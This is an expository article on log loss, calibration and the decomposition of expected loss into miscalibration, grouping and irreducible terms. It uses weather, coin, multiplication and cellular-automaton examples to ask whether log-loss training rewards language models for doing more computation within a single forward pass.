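# Calibration, refinement and the reward for extra computation under log loss

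## What does log loss charge a forecaster, and what counts as being calibrated?

Log loss, the usual penalty for probability forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians use it to grade weather forecasts, and engineers use it, under the name cross-entropy, to train neural networks, including the language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have a high log loss because its forecasts are vague, though people often confuse good calibration with low log loss.

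A language model might be asked whether a certain twelve-digit number is prime and have to answer immediately, without writing out any working. If one forward pass, a single run through its layers, is not enough to work out the answer, the model spreads probability over the possible answers according to how often each is right for such questions. Does training on log loss still reward it for computing more? One could argue that it doesn't, because log loss rewards probabilities that match these frequencies, and the model's already do. But a model that worked out the answer would have almost no loss, while this one incurs a loss every time, which suggests that training does reward more computation. The dispute matters for proposals to build AI that only predicts, such as the Scientist AI design discussed in a later section, because rewarding sharper answers may also reward search inside the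 network.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity (2 raised to the average log loss in bits), also reason better without a written chain of thought. Unwritten reasoning is improving more slowly than written reasoning, though. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written steps. That length doubles every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, compared with 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning. Neither finding isolates why models improve at unwritten reasoning. A model with lower perplexity also knows more facts, and knowledge alone makes some questions easier to answer immediately.

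### What a forecast costs

If the forecast gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, the charge is

loss = −log₂ q bits.

If a forecaster gave a probability of 0.25 to what happened, the log loss is 2 bits, because 0.25 is 1 halved twice. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.014 bits for 0.99 and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. It is zero if the forecaster was certain of the right answer and infinite if they gave it zero probability. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that a few cases with very low probability on the truth can dominate an average. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The choice of unit never changes which forecaster has the lower loss.

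Log loss on a single case depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the class that occurred. Silva Filho and colleagues compare the three-way forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which receive the same loss if the first class occurs. Their average losses over many cases can still differ. If the true proportions are 80%, 20% and 0%, the second forecast loses 0.2 bits more per case on average, because it gives a probability of 0.1 to a class that never occurs. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that log loss is essentially the only score that rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred.

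A made-up climate helps with the remaining definitions. Rain falls on 30 days out of 100. A barometer reads low on 40 of the days, and rain follows on 24 of those. It reads high on the other 60, and rain follows on 6. Four quantities from information theory then describe what forecasters pay on average. (Y is the outcome, X is whatever the forecaster observes, and p stands for true probabilities.)

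- Entropy is the average loss of a forecaster who knows the overall probabilities of Y and nothing more: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). For rain at 30% it comes to 0.88 bits a day.
- Conditional entropy is the average loss of a forecaster who sees X and quotes the true probabilities given X: H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x). With the barometer it comes to 0.67 bits a day.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra loss from quoting q when the true distribution is p: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]. Someone who quotes 90% on low-barometer days, when the true figure is 60%, pays 0.45 bits extra on each of them.
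- Mutual information is the average saving that a sight of X makes possible: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The barometer is worth 0.21 bits a day.

### Why the true probabilities are the cheapest to quote

Fix what the forecaster knows, and let p be the probability of rain given that knowledge. If she quotes q, her expected loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

Up to a constant factor, the slope of L is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so L has a single minimum, at q = p. On a low-barometer day, with p = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.97 bits. Hedging to 0.5 raises the expected loss to 1.00 bits, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 1.42.

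The same result holds for any number of outcomes, because the expected loss equals H(p) + KL(p‖q). The forecaster's choice of q affects only the second term. That term is never negative, because the logarithm is concave, and it is zero only when q equals p. Log loss is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss.

Zero–one loss is 1 when the forecast lies on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives it as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper. The true probability minimizes the expected loss, but so does every other forecast on the same side of one half. Moving from 0.6 to 0.99 on an event that is certain to happen therefore leaves zero–one loss unchanged, while log loss falls from 0.74 bits to 0.014.

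Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that, in practice, proper scores encourage forecasters to be honest and to make careful assessments. The incentive to be honest follows from the algebra above. Showing that proper scores also encourage care takes a further step, because the algebra holds p fixed and a more careful forecaster would have a different p.

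*Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) distinguishes two readings of the theorem. On the subjective reading, p is what the forecaster believes, and she expects to score best by reporting it. On the objective reading, p is the distribution that generates the outcomes, and the correct distribution scores best. Training fits the objective reading, since weight updates come from outcomes. So for a network, "honest" can only mean roughly that the forecast matches the frequency of the outcome among cases that look alike in everything the network has computed about them.

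That frequency changes when the network computes something new. A forecaster with a barometer and one without can both quote the right probabilities for what they know, yet the first's average log loss is still 0.21 bits a day lower. Strict propriety only ranks the reports a forecaster could make from the same information, so expected loss can still be lower with different information. The quick argument for "no" mistakenly treats the best report from a given computation as the best that any computation could deliver.

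### Calibration, and the forecaster who always quotes the base rate

The classic statement of calibration comes from Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of the events to which the forecaster gives 30%, about 30% should occur in the long run. In symbols, a forecaster f for a yes-or-no outcome is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that it quotes.

With more than two outcomes, s is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and calibration requires the outcomes to occur in those proportions among the cases that received that list. Silva Filho and colleagues caution that many authors check only the probability of the top-ranked outcome, which is a much weaker test.

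Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. The survey reproduces a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of those, or 53%. The apparent underestimation is well within what chance could produce in fifteen cases.

Suppose a forecaster in the made-up climate ignores the barometer and forecasts 30% every day. Her forecast never changes, so conditioning on it has no effect, and P(Y = 1 | f(X) = 0.3) = P(Y = 1) = 0.3. She is therefore perfectly calibrated. She could be calibrated in any climate by always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, provided she knew it.

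| Forecaster | Quotes on low days | Quotes on high days | Calibrated? | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quotes the base rate | 30% | 30% | yes | 0.88 bits |
| Reads the barometer correctly | 60% | 10% | yes | 0.67 bits |
| Overrates a low reading | 90% | 10% | no | 0.85 bits |

The third forecaster is badly miscalibrated on 40 days out of 100 but still scores better than the first, because the barometer is informative enough to improve his forecasts even when he uses it clumsily. He may also be honest, if he believes the 90% he states. The first forecaster would be dishonest if she had read the barometer and kept the reading to herself, but her calibration would be no worse. A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster knows, and a set of forecasts is calibrated if it matches the observed frequencies. Neither property guarantees that the forecasts are informative,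 meaning that they distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose beliefs follow the rules of probability, including when she updates them, expects her honest forecasts to be well calibrated. Her actual record can still be poor, and Dawid thought the result had destructive implications for the theory of coherence.

Calibrated forecasts of continuous quantities, such as wind speed, can also differ in how informative they are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulate outcomes in two steps. First, a number μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, then the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Their ideal forecaster sees μ and quotes the second distribution. Their "climatological" forecaster, the continuous version of the base-rate forecaster, always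 quotes a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The two look the same on the standard graphical check for calibration, and the climatological forecaster passes two of the paper's three formal tests. Its log loss, however, is higher by an average of exactly half a bit per forecast (half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variances). Gneiting and colleagues recommend judging forecasters by how concentrated their distributions are, subject to calibration.

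### One pass, one set of weights

A language model can't take new measurements as a weather forecaster can. Its input already contains the whole question, but how much the network has computed from it by the last layer varies. In a transformer, the standard design, the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider, so more happens in parallel, but it adds no layers through which one result can feed the next. To get more steps in sequence, the model has to write a token and read it back in.

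Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between the input and the next token in Google's Gemma 3 models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens. That makes 11,662 steps at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. A more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, but thousands of steps leave room for a good deal of computation that the model doesn't write out.

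He et al. study a task in which the input is a sequence of elements of A₅, a mathematical group with 60 members, and the answer is their product. Drawing on earlier work in complexity theory, they show that on long enough sequences no transformer of fixed depth does better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60, unless it writes out intermediate steps. This result also sets a floor on log loss. If the network drew its answer at random from its forecast, its chance of being right would equal the average probability it gives to the correct answer, so that average cannot noticeably exceed 1/60. Because minus the logarithm is convex, the average loss cannot fall noticeably below log₂ 60, about 5.9 bits. A forecast that gives each of the 60 answers equal probability is calibrated, and a single pass cannot do noticeably better.

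On shorter sequences, by contrast, small transformers without a written chain stayed accurate in He and colleagues' experiments as long as they could track the input in one pass, and deeper networks stayed accurate on longer sequences. When a model hedges on a sequence this short, the hedge reflects what its weights have learned so far, and better weights would remove it.

Training, however, chooses one set of weights for all questions. Dawid and Musio describe fitting a model as finding the parameters that minimise the total score over all the cases. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, likewise define a classifier's risk as its average loss over the whole distribution of inputs. In the extreme case, a model has a single adjustable number, which it outputs whatever the input. The best setting under log loss is then the overall frequency of the outcome,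 so training produces the base-rate forecaster. A large network has billions of parameters and can treat questions differently, but the same parameters are still used for all of them. A change that improves predictions on one kind of question can make others worse, and each kind affects the average in proportion to how often it comes up. If working out an answer would reduce the loss by 5 bits on a question that accounts for one prediction in a billion, the average loss would fall by five billionths of a bit.

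## How does expected log loss split into miscalibration and refinement?

The forecaster who overrated a low barometer was badly calibrated but still had a lower log loss than the one who always quoted the base rate. This can happen because a forecaster's average log loss is exactly the sum of the loss from quoting wrong probabilities (miscalibration) and the loss that would remain if those probabilities were corrected (refinement). The split holds for any number of outcomes.

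This section uses one example throughout. A fair coin toss gives a result X. An event then happens (Y = 1) with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, so overall it happens half the time. Four forecasters see the coin and state a probability for the event. The vague one always says 0.5. The accurate one says 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, the overconfident one says 0.99 and 0.01, and the reckless one says 0.9999 and 0.0001. The coin and the vague forecaster come from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado.

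### Two terms

S is the forecast, and C is the true distribution of outcomes among the cases that receive that forecast. For example, when the overconfident forecaster says 0.99, the event happens 90% of the time, so C is 0.9.

Now collect all the cases that receive one particular forecast s. Outcome y occurs in this group with probability C(y) and costs −log₂ s(y), so the average loss in the group is

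−Σ C(y) log₂ s(y).

Subtracting and adding Σ C(y) log₂ C(y) turns this into

−Σ C(y) log₂ C(y) + Σ C(y) log₂ [C(y)/s(y)] = H(C) + KL(C‖s).

This is the formula that made honest reporting optimal in the last section, with C in the place of p. The last step is to average over all the groups, weighting each by how often its forecast comes up. The average of H(C) is the conditional entropy H(Y|S), so

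expected log loss = E[KL(C‖S)] + H(Y|S).

The KL term is the miscalibration loss. It is zero exactly when S equals C, which is the definition of calibration. H(Y|S) is the refinement loss, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows both S and C. The vague forecaster has a miscalibration loss of 0 bits and a refinement loss of 1 bit, while the overconfident forecaster has losses of 0.208 and 0.469 bits, respectively.

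### Three terms

Refinement loss includes both uncertainty that nobody could remove by studying the input and uncertainty that the forecaster could have removed but didn't. To separate them, let Q be the true distribution of Y given the whole input X. The forecast is a function of X, so each forecast corresponds to a group of inputs, and C is the average of Q over that group. The vague forecaster gives every input the same forecast, so its only group contains both heads, where Q is 0.9, and tails, where Q is 0.1, and C is 0.5.

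Imagine someone who quotes C itself, and work out her expected loss in two ways. If we sort the cases by S, her numbers are right for every group, and her loss is H(Y|S). If we sort them by X instead, the same algebra with Q in the place of C gives E[KL(Q‖C)] + H(Y|X). Both calculations describe the same loss, so

H(Y|S) = E[KL(Q‖C)] + H(Y|X).

The new KL term is therefore H(Y|S) − H(Y|X), the amount by which uncertainty about Y would fall if someone who had only the forecast were also shown the input. Information theorists write it I(Y;X|S), the mutual information between Y and X given S. Putting everything together,

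expected log loss = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X).

These are the miscalibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. In bits, the four forecasters pay:

| Forecaster | After heads / tails | Miscalibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| Accurate | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.677 |
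| Reckless | 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.860 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.329 |

The overconfident forecaster still does better than the vague one. The reckless forecaster tells heads from tails just as well, but his expected loss is higher than that of someone who ignores the coin, because one time in ten the outcome goes against him and he incurs a loss of 13.3 bits. The break-even point is a stated probability close to 0.999, where the expected loss is 0.998 bits.

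A calibrated forecaster can still have a large grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to everyone in a group. In one subgroup everyone has cancer, and in the other 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, 60% matches the average rate for the group but not the rate in either subgroup. The grouping loss is then 0.61 bits per person, out of a refinement loss of 0.97 bits.

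Loss is irreducible only relative to a given input. Suppose a hidden ten-sided die decides when the outcome goes against the coin. Someone who could see both the coin and the die would predict the event perfectly, and the loss would fall from 0.469 bits to zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado cover this case by adding a fourth term for what a hidden state of the world would reveal beyond X. For a language model predicting the next token, X is the text so far, so facts that neither the text nor the training data reveal count towards the irreducible loss.

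### The same split under other names

The idea started with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Berta and colleagues credit the two-term version to Sanders in 1963 and the three-term version to Murphy in 1973. In 1982, DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split to every proper score, but only for events with two outcomes. They described the least refined calibrated forecaster as one who always gives the base rate, and the most refined as one who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right.

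*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves the result for any finite number of outcomes. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* (Weijs and colleagues, 2010) introduces the version for log loss in terms of KL divergence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the whole family from one rule about nested levels of information. Under log loss, each step to a richer level lowers the best achievable loss by the mutual information that the step adds.

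Meteorologists usually start from the base rate and work down. Since H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S), the two-term identity becomes

expected log loss = H(Y) − I(Y;S) + E[KL(C‖S)],

which they read as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the overconfident forecaster that is 1 − 0.531 + 0.208 = 0.677 bits. The name of the last term is unfortunate, because a higher "reliability" means a less reliable forecaster. Resolution is what the forecast reveals about the outcome, and grouping loss is what it could have revealed and didn't, so the two always add up to I(Y;X), here 0.531 bits.

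"Sharpness" has two meanings. Bröcker mentions it as another name for resolution, and Berta and colleagues use it that way. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) do too in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, and note that under log loss it is the mutual information between prediction and outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery instead mean how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. The reckless forecaster is the sharpest of the four in their sense, but ties with the accurate and overconfident forecasters in Bröcker's. "Refinement" can also be confusing, because a more refined forecaster in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense is a better one, whereas a high refinement loss is bad.

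Refinement can depend on the forecaster as well as the data, because a forecaster may give the same forecast for different inputs. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) argues in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* that refinement depends only on the data, but assumes that different inputs always lead to different forecasts. The forecast then identifies the input, so grouping loss is zero and only H(Y|X) remains. If this were always so, a predictor could never improve its refinement without new inputs, and further computation on the same input would be worthless. The vague forecaster breaks the assumption, as does any network that gives the same hedged forecast for questions with different answers.

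### What relabelling can and cannot repair

Suppose that someone takes a finished forecaster and changes only its labels, saying g(s) wherever it said s. If the cases stay sorted by the original forecast, the derivation of the two-term identity goes through as before:

expected log loss after relabelling = E[KL(C‖g(S))] + H(Y|S).

The choice of g affects only the KL term, which is zero when g replaces each forecast with the true frequencies in its group. So the refinement loss is the lowest loss that any relabelling can reach, and the miscalibration loss is the amount by which the best relabelling reduces the loss. Berta and colleagues prove this for every proper loss. Bröcker's paper contains an early form of the result, and Foster and Hart (2022) state it for the Brier score in *Calibeating*.

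In Foster and Hart's picture, a forecaster sorts days into bins and puts a label on each bin. Recalibration changes the labels but leaves every day in its bin, which limits how much it can reduce the loss. The vague forecaster has only one bin, and no label can bring its loss below 1 bit, because the forecast is the same whatever the coin showed. A fifth forecaster reads the coin backwards, saying 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. Its loss is 3.0 bits, far higher than any earlier result, but its refinement loss is only 0.469 bits. Swapping the two labels would make it as good as the accurate forecaster.

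Relabelling can also lose information. If g gives two bins the same label, anyone who sees only the new forecasts can no longer tell the bins apart. Strictly increasing maps, such as temperature scaling, avoid this. Temperature scaling, the usual method for neural networks, multiplies all the log-probabilities by a single fitted number and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It keeps the bins distinct, so refinement loss doesn't change. A common practice is to build a score that ranks cases and then calibrate it. Tasche (2021) warns that unless the score follows the order of the true probabilities closely enough, the final forecasts may be less accurate than they could have been.

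Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can still guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart show how to repair another forecaster's forecasts as they arrive, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the original forecaster's entire calibration term, and Foster and Hart extend the approach to the logarithmic score. Both procedures need only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, whereas reducing grouping loss requires a way to distinguish the cases within a bin.

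In a simulation with known true probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated a logistic model that used one of two relevant features. The miscalibration term fell almost to zero, but the grouping term hardly changed. Giving the model the second feature reduced the grouping term substantially, and rounding its scores to a few values increased it. Recalibration has the same limit for the model that must give an immediate answer on whether a twelve-digit number is prime. It can correct the probability the model assigns to such numbers, but the model can't separate primes from composites without computing something about each number.

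### The Brier score ranks the forecasters differently

For an event coded 0 or 1, the same derivation works for the Brier score with squared differences in the place of KL divergences:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

Under the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities within a bin. The vague forecaster scores 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.09 is irreducible. The accurate forecaster scores 0.09, the overconfident one 0.098 and the reckless one 0.100. The reckless forecaster therefore does only slightly worse than the accurate one and far better than the vague one, whereas under log loss it does worse than the vague one. Someone who said 1 after heads and 0 after tails would have a Brier score of 0.10 but an infinite log loss.

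Bröcker's paper explains when such disagreements can arise. He calls one forecast sufficient for another if someone who has the first could use it, with a random device if necessary, to reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second. A forecast that is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. The reckless forecaster's statements are sufficient for the vague one's, since anyone can ignore them and say 0.5. But once a forecaster is miscalibrated, the order of the total scores can depend on which score we use, because extra miscalibration may outweigh the extra resolution. So a fall in a network's log loss does not by itself show that the network has become better at telling cases apart. Berta and colleagues found that the miscalibration and refinement terms reach their lowest points at different times in training.

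### Why the terms are hard to measure

We can measure total log loss by averaging the loss over a test set, but to split it we need C, which we can't observe. A network's forecasts are continuous, so most values occur only once, and the observed frequency in a group of one is either 0 or 1. Using these frequencies as C would put refinement loss at zero and count the entire loss as miscalibration. Bröcker's follow-up paper, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), warns of a milder form of this error, in which decomposing the sample average overstates what recalibration could achieve.

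The standard remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat everything in a bin as one forecast. Wide bins hide miscalibration. If we put all of the overconfident forecaster's forecasts in one bin, the average forecast is 0.5 and so is the average outcome. The 0.208 bits of miscalibration disappear, and 0.531 bits of grouping loss appear. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning can raise grouping loss but never lower it. Narrow bins create false miscalibration, because chance makes the frequency in a small bin differ from the forecast. For a calibrated forecaster who says 0.5, a bin of ten cases shows about 0.08 bits of false miscalibration on average.

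Binning becomes impractical with many classes. If forecasts came only in tenths, there would be 11 possible forecasts for two classes and 92,378 for ten, and a language model's forecast covers tens of thousands of tokens. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid bins by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar forecasts, giving closer ones more weight. The bias of their estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the number of cases, but estimation still gets harder with more classes. They also point out that refinement loss is no easier to estimate than miscalibration loss. The total is easy to measure, so subtracting an estimate of either term from it gives an estimate of the other, but any error in the first estimate carries over to the second.

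Another method, based on the recalibration identity, is to fit a relabelling on some of the data, apply it to the rest and count the reduction in loss as miscalibration. A fitted relabelling can't on average beat the best one, so this method underestimates miscalibration on average and overestimates refinement loss. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested it on problems built from real classifiers, with known true values. Their best all-round version recovered a median of only 37% of the squared calibration error with two classes and 30% with more. The shortfall equals the miscalibration that remains after the fitted relabelling, and this also holds for log loss. They also prove that no estimator is unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

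On small data sets, recalibration can even increase log loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four models on GermanCredit, a credit-risk data set, over 100 random splits. Average log loss on the test cases rose by 10% to 21% for all four models, while the Brier score rose by less than 4%. This is probably because the fitted curves moved some forecasts close to 0 or 1, which, as with the reckless forecaster, raises the Brier score only a little but raises log loss a lot.

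Grouping loss is harder still to estimate, because it depends on Q, and a data set normally contains each input only once, with one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take the cases that share a score, divide the inputs into regions and compare the outcome frequencies. If a score of 0.7 covers two equally large regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss in that group is at least 0.035 bits, and a finer division might reveal more. They applied the method, with the Brier score, to 15 image classifiers. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. On ordinary photographs,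 they found little or no grouping loss. They also tested a language model that sorted questions into topics, and found no grouping loss on topics it had been trained on but some on new topics.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues drew their regions in the output of each network's second-to-last layer. They could therefore separate only inputs that the network represented differently at that layer. If a network hasn't computed which of two numbers is prime by then, and represents both the same way, dividing up the layer's output can't reveal the resulting grouping loss.

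## What can be left to refine when the question already fixes the answer?

The product of 8331 and 5015 is 41,779,965, so its ten-thousands digit is 7. The factors determine that digit, so the irreducible loss H(Y|X) is zero. A predictor that must answer before it has time to multiply is still uncertain. If the ten digits are equally likely across the questions it gets, its best forecast is 10% for each, which gives an expected log loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per question. That forecast is calibrated, so the miscalibration loss is also zero. By the three-term identity, all 3.32 bits are grouping loss.

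The digit looks random to the predictor because the predictor has not worked out information that the question contains. More work on the factors would remove this computational uncertainty, while no amount of work would help predict the roll of a ten-sided die. Someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes could not tell the digit from such a roll.

Small transformers can get stuck partway through learning to multiply. In school multiplication, each column adds certain products of single digits to a carry from the column on its right, and the last digit of the total goes into the answer. For two four-digit factors, the ten-thousands digit depends on 13 of the 16 digit products. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 of these multiplications, with the answer written from right to left. It quickly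 learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but the loss on the other four stopped falling. The network got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and neither longer training nor a 12-layer model helped. If it always got the four easier digits right, it got the other four right a little over 60% of the time on average, so it had learned something about them.

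When Bai and colleagues also trained the two-layer network to predict each column's total, including the carry, it reached 99% accuracy. The earlier loss on the middle digits was therefore grouping loss that better weights could remove without changing the architecture.

### What a partial computation recovers

Let Z be anything the predictor could compute from the question X, such as a column total. Since X determines Z, knowing both tells us no more than knowing X, so I(Y;X|S) = I(Y;X,Z|S). The chain rule for mutual information then gives

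I(Y;X|S) = I(Y;Z|S) + I(Y;X|S,Z).

The left side is the grouping loss. On the right, I(Y;Z|S) is the part that Z recovers and I(Y;X|S,Z) is the part that remains. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's terms, Z adds a level of information between the forecast and the full input.

Suppose the predictor has added up the products in the column and narrowed the carry to two consecutive, equally likely values. The digit is then one of two values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Z has recovered the other 2.32 bits, and working out the carry would recover the last bit.

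If Z is a copy of the question, however, I(Y;Z|S) is the full 3.32 bits, even though copying brings the predictor no closer to the digit. This is because mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could get out of Z. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. If we replace each sentence with a unique serial number, the numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as a language model's internal representations do, but the representations are far more useful.

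### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal user of information with a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f in V takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a forecast. The set must also allow predictors to ignore the input: if some member of V makes a certain forecast for one x, another member must make it for every x and for ∅. Xu and colleagues then define

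H_V(Y|X) = the lowest value of E[−log₂ f[x](y)] over all f in V,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

(Strictly, "lowest value" means the infimum, since V may have no best member.) The second quantity, called predictive V-information, is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best log loss available within V. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. Adding predictors to V can never raise H_V. For predictors that can't multiply, the factors carry no V-information about the middle digit, but the column total carries all 3.32 bits if some member of V can read off its last digit.

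So multiplying creates usable information. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem in Shannon's theory that no function t can increase mutual information: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The Shannon information is 3.32 bits both before and after the multiplication, and only the V-information rises. It can rise only if t performs a computation that the predictors in V can't. If V contained the combination "apply t, then f" for every f in V, any forecast made from t(X) could also be made from X, and applying t would not increase the V-information.

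Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. With a known public key and unlimited computation, the plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. An ordinary text classifier can predict the topic from the plain text but gets almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decryption makes the information usable without adding any Shannon information.

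Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to what Z adds to something the predictor already has. With S as the baseline, this is

I_V(Z→Y|S) = H_V(Y|S) − H_V(Y|S,Z),

the usable counterpart of I(Y;Z|S). To estimate such quantities, they train two simple classifiers, one on the baseline alone and one on the baseline together with a layer of a network, and subtract the losses. They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, taking as the baseline its representation of each word without context. When they scored each layer separately and subtracted the baseline's score, the first contextual layer was ahead of the second by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16) at predicting parts of speech. With the baseline available to both classifiers, the gap was 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20). About half of the second layer's apparent deficit was therefore information that the word alone already supplied.

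How hard a question is depends on V as well as on the question. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), a cellular automaton (a grid of cells, each updated from its neighbours) with 321 parameters learns the local rules of long multiplication. It remains 100% accurate on numbers 683 times as long as those in training. Transformers fail on the same representation.

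V-entropy also depends only on the best predictor in V, even if training would never find it. Some two-layer transformer can multiply four-digit numbers, so H_V for the class of two-layer transformers is close to zero, but ordinary training left a substantial loss. A measure of the uncertainty a trained network will leave must account for how hard it is to find the predictor.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

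Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same objection to V-entropy. Their own measure covers a whole data set and counts the length of the predictor as well as its loss. For a time limit T, take all programs that can sample from their forecasts and state their probabilities within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(Y|X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The time-bounded entropy H_T(Y|X) is the expected log loss of P*, and the epiplexity S_T(Y|X) is its length. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to an observer with that much time, and epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can put to use.

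A million questions about middle digits have a time-bounded entropy of about 3.32 million bits if T is too short for any multiplication, because P* is then a tiny program that gives every digit a probability of 10%. If T is long enough, P* multiplies, so the time-bounded entropy is zero and the epiplexity is the length of a multiplication program.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and count the computation for both training and running them toward the limit. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This estimate is near zero for a network that learns nothing, because its curve is flat, and also for one that learns everything at once.

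One of their experiments uses elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network sees a random starting row of 64 cells and must predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row determines the answer, so irreducible loss is zero under every rule. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on 100 million tokens for each of three rules:

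| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (periodic patterns) | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 (chaotic patterns) | makes no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 (complex, partly regular patterns) | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

The programs that generated the three data sets are almost identical and take equally little compute to run. How much the networks could predict depended on whether they could find a shortcut through the 48 steps. The flat curve for rule 30 shows only that these networks found no shortcut within their budget. The loss on middle digits was also flat until Bai and colleagues changed the training.

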